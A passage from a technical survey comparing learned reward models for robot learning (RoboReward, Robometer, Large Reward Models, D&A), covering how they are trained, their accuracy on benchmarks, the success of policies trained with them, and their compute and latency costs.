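- **1:** nothing relevant to the task has changed.
- **2:** there is a small but insufficient change.
- **3:** there is good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are missing.
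- **4:** one minor requirement is missing.
- **5:** the final state meets every requirement.

As in RL-VLM-F, a slow general model supplies labels and a second model learns from them, but here the labelling happens once for all tasks. The team considers its labelling procedure too slow to run while a robot is learning.

They chose progress grades after testing three kinds of learned reward on three simulated tasks. Policies trained on a learned success-or-failure reward did clearly worse than policies trained on a learned progress reward. Five grades worked about as well as a continuous score and are easier for people to assign consistently.

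Robometer gets its progress labels from time. Image t of a T-image expert demonstration has a target of t/T. That rule fails if the robot carries a cup halfway and drops it, so Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues give failed attempts no progress target. They use them in comparisons instead, which come from three sources:

- Two attempts at the same task, one of them more successful.
- Two videos of different tasks, with an instruction that fits only one. The progress target for the other is zero.
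- A normal clip and the same clip with part of it played backwards. The progress target falls as the robot undoes its work.

Training adds three cross-entropy losses with equal weight:

total loss = preference loss + progress loss + success loss

The model predicts progress by dividing the scale from 0 to 1 into ten bins and assigning a probability to each. The reward is the average of the bin centres, weighted by those probabilities. A separate output predicts preferences between attempts, but the outputs share almost the whole network, so learning to compare attempts also changes the progress estimates.

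Large Reward Models also treats time as progress. Wu, Yuan and colleagues take 11 evenly spaced images from each episode and label them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. The progress model learns to predict these numbers, and the completion model learns to predict whether the task is finished. The comparison model is trained with DPO to prefer the later of two images. The team describes no failed attempts in the training data. The labels also rise when the robot pauses or wanders away from the object.

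### How accurate the rewards are

RoboRewardBench, the test set that accompanies RoboReward, contains 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, and a person checked every grade. The score is the average distance between the predicted grade and the correct one. If the five grades were equally common, always answering 3 would give an error of 1.2. These are some of the 22 models that the team tested:

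| Model | Average error, all datasets | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B, before fine-tuning | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen3-VL 4B, before fine-tuning | 1.032 | 0.929 |

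GPT-5 mini's second place probably overstates how well it grades. Artificial failures entered the dataset only if they passed GPT-5 mini's check, so the benchmark leaves out many cases that the model would have graded differently. The people who verified the test grades also saw its explanations. This may be why it did better than GPT-5 and GPT-5.2.

The RoboArena grades come from people who watched the policies being tested. On those videos, GPT-5 mini did slightly worse than Qwen3-VL 8B did before any robot training. Fine-tuning the 8B model reduced its error by 9% there, compared with 25% on average over all the datasets.

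The artificial failures helped mainly on the parts of the benchmark other than RoboArena. Without them, the 4B model's average error rose to 1.450, worse than before fine-tuning, but its error on RoboArena stayed about the same (0.797). RoboArena uses only one kind of robot, and the training data already contained real failures from that robot. Artificial failures could help with robots for which nobody has recorded real ones.

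Accuracy also varied widely between datasets. RoboReward 8B had an average error of 0.10 on one set of pick-and-place videos and 1.39 on videos of two arms handling a towel.

Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues tested their model on new recordings from scenes that were not in its training data. Of the six embodiments in this test set, counting human hands as one, three were also new to the model. One measure is the correlation between reward and time during successful attempts. The other is Kendall's τ, which shows how well the final rewards rank failed, partly successful and successful attempts:

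τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

| Training of Robometer | Correlation with time | Kendall's τ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and comparisons, no failed attempts | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Progress and comparisons, with failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

The correlation barely changes, but it is a weak test, since a reward that simply rose with time would score a perfect 1. The ranking of attempts improves much more. If there are no ties, the share of pairs in the right order rises from 66% (τ = 0.31) to 82% (τ = 0.64).

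RoboReward 4B reached a τ of 0.50 on these recordings. The 8B version scored lower, at 0.47, despite its clear lead on RoboReward's own benchmark. Robometer reached 0.55 when trained only on RoboReward's data, so Robometer's training method and its larger dataset both seem to help.

Robometer takes in two videos at once and directly predicts which one is preferred. When the team switched to Bradley-Terry, which scores each video separately, τ fell to 0.33.

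They also compared Robometer's preferences with those of GPT-5 mini, prompted in the style of RL-VLM-F with only the last image of each attempt. When the attempts differed in quality, Robometer picked the better one 82.5% of the time and GPT-5 mini 55.5%. The prompt allowed GPT-5 mini to abstain, and abstentions presumably counted as errors, so its score can't be compared directly with the accuracy of random guessing.

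In Large Reward Models, fine-tuning lowered the average progress error from 0.378 to 0.302. If the test images are spread evenly over the 11 labels, as in training, that is still worse than always answering 0.5, which would give an error of about 0.27. The model is more useful for ranking. On attempts by a simulated robot, it put 80% of pairs in the right order before reinforcement learning and 93% afterwards. Fine-tuning barely changed its accuracy at judging completion, which went from 69.2% to 69.4%.

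### What robots learned from the rewards

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues tried RoboReward 8B on a WidowX robot arm. They used DSRL, a method that leaves a pretrained diffusion policy unchanged and learns which noise to feed into it. The reward came once, at the end of each attempt. After 6,000 steps of practice per task, the success rates in 20 trials were:

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey, % | Opening a drawer, % |
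|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before practice) | 5 | 10 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10 | 45 |
| RoboReward 8B | 50 | 80 |
| A person | 75 | 90 |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model trained for robotics, made some basic mistakes when judging attempts to open a drawer. It gave a 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slid to one side of the handle and the drawer stayed shut, and a 2 to an attempt that opened the drawer. When the team prompted it to describe the failed attempt, it generated a description in which the fingers closed around the handle and pulled.

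In simulation, the same team found a strong correlation (0.83) between a reward model's accuracy and the success of the resulting policy. Most of the reward models in this test were checkpoints of one model at different stages of training, which probably differ more in how many errors they make than in what kind. This may explain why accuracy predicted success well here, despite the finding that label accuracy predicts it poorly.

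Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues used DSRL with π₀, a pretrained VLA policy, on a Franka arm that had to move a bowl from a dish rack to the table. In about 40 minutes of practice, Robometer's rewards raised success from 20% to 85%. With RoboReward 4B, success reached 55%. On a two-part task, putting corn in a pot and then putting the lid on, success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

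In these experiments, the reward model also detected when the task was complete, so a false success rewarded the wrong behaviour and ended the attempt early. On the bowl task, RoboReward produced 6 true successes and 45 false ones, often because the robot had picked up the wrong object. Robometer produced 18 true successes and no false ones.

RoboReward was designed to grade an attempt once, at the end, and checking for success during the attempt is harder. If a model checks each failed attempt 30 times, with an independent 1% chance of a false success each time, it will wrongly mark 26% of failed attempts as successes. The team also used the 4B version, although the 8B version had lower error on RoboReward's benchmark.

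Wu, Yuan and colleagues compared all three systems in ManiSkill3, a robot simulator. They improved a pretrained policy with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, and requested a reward every ten steps:

| Source of the reward | Success, % |
|---|---|
| None (the policy before practice) | 55.6 |
| RoboReward 8B | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B progress, before fine-tuning | 54.4 |
| Large Reward Models, all three rewards added | 55.3 |
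| Robometer | 57.4 |
| Large Reward Models, progress only | 58.9 |
| The simulator's own reward | 60.7 |

The ranking of the learned rewards is uncertain. Even the simulator's reward added only five points, so there was little room for improvement. Each row comes from a single training run tested with five random seeds, and results varied by one to three points between seeds.

The same team found a larger effect on real robots. They used the fine-tuned model to score 60 recorded attempts per task and trained the policy to copy the best ones, with no reinforcement learning. Average success over four tasks rose from 34% to 65%. Using scores from Qwen3-VL without fine-tuning raised the average to only 48% and lowered success on two tasks, including drawer opening, where it fell from 47% to 18%. Qwen3-VL's scores without fine-tuning worked slightly better than the fine-tuned model's on pulling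 a tissue from a box.

Each of the three teams found that its model did best in its own tests. Each team chose a setting that suited its model, such as one grade per attempt or a reward every few steps, though this doesn't mean the tests were unfair.

### Can a good prompt replace robot training?

Memmel, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *D&A*, argue that a general VLM can match these models without fine-tuning. The main problem, they say, is that a VLM told what the robot is supposed to do tends to assume the robot did it. They gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt and asked it for rewards for "unfolding the shirt". It wrote code that rewarded any change between consecutive images.

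D&A, short for "describe and assess", therefore hides the instruction during part of the process:

1. The VLM receives the video and the instruction, and lists the objects in the scene, whether or not they matter for the task.
2. In a separate call, it describes what the robot does. It receives the video and the list, but not the instruction.
3. In a third call, it receives the instruction and the description. It writes down what success would look like and scores each moment from 0 to 1.

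RL-VLM-F also asks for a description before a judgment, but it includes the goal in both prompts. D&A's final model call doesn't use the video, so it cannot correct a mistake in the description. To limit the cost, D&A describes only a few images, for example eight, and interpolates the rewards between them.

D&A roughly matched RoboReward and Robometer on the benchmarks when it used Gemini 3 Flash. With GPT-6 Astra, it beat all seven competing methods on all three benchmarks, including RoboRewardBench and Robometer's test recordings. Four of the D&A researchers had also worked on Robometer, so they had no obvious reason to set Robometer up badly. In three real-robot experiments, the D&A team reports success rate gains of 95%, 15% and 45% over other rewards.

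D&A can use a stronger VLM as soon as one is available, without the retraining a fine-tuned model needs. But D&A needs the complete video, so it can't be used to stop a robot halfway through an attempt. *Demo2Reward* (2026) uses a few demonstrations to improve the instructions given to a VLM.

An independent test also suggests that robot training isn't always necessary. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models*, trained policies inside a world model, a network that generates video of what would happen if the robot took certain actions. A reward model then judged whether each generated attempt succeeded. The team tested the finished policies in LIBERO, a simulated benchmark of household tasks. The two columns differ in whether the world model had seen one demonstration of each test task:

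| Source of the reward | No demonstrations, % | One per task, % |
|---|---|---|
| None (the policy before practice) | 43.4 | 43.4 |
| Small classifier trained on ten demonstrations | 31.7 | 40.0 |
| Qwen3-VL without robot training | 49.4 | 54.5 |
| Robometer | 50.6 | 53.2 |

Qwen3-VL did about as well as Robometer, even though Robometer's training data included LIBERO tasks from the test. The small classifier left the policies worse than they were without practice. It was trained only on expert demonstrations, one for each of ten tasks, and misjudged the clumsier generated attempts. The small reward models in earlier sections train on hundreds or thousands of labels, usually of the robot's own behaviour, so this result is weak evidence about them.

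Wang, Yu and colleagues also filtered out some false successes by generating a second video of each apparently successful attempt, with the same actions but different random noise. They discarded the attempt if Qwen3-VL did not judge the second video a success. This raised the Qwen3-VL results to 52.3% and 57.1%, but it required another video and another query for every apparent success.

### Training, memory and waiting time

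Training Robometer took about two days on four H200 data-centre graphics cards, or roughly 190 card-hours. The dataset takes up about 6 terabytes. Training ran for 6,500 updates with 64 pairs of videos each. That is 416,000 pairs, or at most 832,000 videos, so the model cannot have seen all of the million recordings. RoboReward's published settings imply about 4,200 updates with 32 examples each, and producing its labels also required calls to GPT-5 mini. Both teams released their weights, so other researchers can use the models without repeating this work.

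They still have to run the model. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 4-billion-parameter model take up 8 gigabytes and those of an 8-billion-parameter model 16, before any memory for processing images. It can make sense to run such a model as a separate service, on a different graphics card from the policy. Wu, Yuan and colleagues measured how long one request to such a service takes on an RTX 6000 Ada, a workstation card:

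| Type of reward | Seconds per request |
|---|---|
| Task completion | 0.34 |
| Progress | 0.36 |
| Comparison of two images | 7.1 |

The comparison takes 20 times as long mainly because the model writes a short explanation before it answers.

Their simulated training runs lasted about 768,000 steps each. Requesting a progress reward for every step would take 77 hours if the service handled one request at a time. The team requested one every 10 steps and reused it in between, which cuts the time to under 8 hours. Requesting comparisons every 10 steps would take more than six days. Handling several requests at once would shorten all these times. Requesting progress rewards every 5 steps instead of every 10 did not improve the policy, and requesting them every 16 steps made it only slightly worse.

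On a real robot, a delay of a third of a second per step would noticeably slow the arm. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues avoided this by storing the robot's experience first and filling in the rewards in parallel. The policy trained between attempts, so it didn't need each reward immediately. The delay matters even less when rewards come once per attempt. The WidowX experiment ran for 6,000 steps with at most 70 per attempt, which means at least 86 attempts, so a few hundred requests would probably have been enough.

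A fixed model also avoids the cost of relabelling.

### When a shared model is cheaper

Luu and colleagues needed 3.6 seconds per preference label for PLARE, and the progress model could process ten requests in that time. As a rough comparison, if the small reward model's running time is negligible, the progress model takes less time whenever it handles fewer than ten requests for each label that the small model would need.

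| Training run | Labels for a small model | Requests to a shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator, 1 million steps, a reward every 10 steps | 10,000 labels, 10 hours | 100,000 requests, 10 hours |
| Simulator, 1 million steps, a reward every step | 10,000 labels, 10 hours | 1 million requests, 100 hours |
| Simulator, 1 million steps, a reward every 10 steps, few labels | 500 labels, 30 minutes | 100,000 requests, 10 hours |
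| Real robot, 18,200 steps, a reward every 10 steps | 720 labels, 43 minutes | 1,820 requests, 11 minutes |

The figure of 500 labels is CoRe's labeling budget, and the last row uses the drawer task from SPEAR's real-robot test. The label times are for Gemini and the request times are for a local graphics card, so the table compares waiting time rather than money.

A small model therefore tends to need less compute for long runs in a simulator, especially if it needs few labels or the policy needs a reward at every step. A shared model needs less compute on real robots and in offline learning, where there are fewer steps to score. On a real robot, the difference in computing time is small compared with the 5.6 hours of practice that the drawer task took. The shared model's greater benefit is that its reward is ready before the first attempt, with no labels to collect and no reward model to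 tune.

A shared model trained from scratch has to be used for many tasks to justify its cost. If an hour on one graphics card costs as much as an hour of querying, Robometer's 190 card-hours cost as much as labeling about 19 tasks with 10,000 labels each. This estimate excludes the work of assembling a million recordings.

A shared model that does poorly on a particular group of tasks may need further training. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues adapted Robometer to RoboFAC, a dataset of successful and failed attempts at 16 tasks, in about eight hours on one workstation GPU. This raised Kendall's τ from 0.44 to 0.79. The original Qwen3-VL reached only 0.07 after the same training, so most of the benefit depended on Robometer's earlier training. Eight hours averages half an hour per task, but RoboFAC contains more than 10,000 recorded attempts, and a new task wouldn't have that many.

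Fixed weights are also a weakness. If the policy learns to drop corn beside the pot because the shared model counts that as success, the model will keep rewarding it, whereas new labels could correct a small reward model. A possible compromise is to use the shared model as the labeller, as VLP does. A small reward model could then learn from Robometer's preferences and supply the reward at every step.
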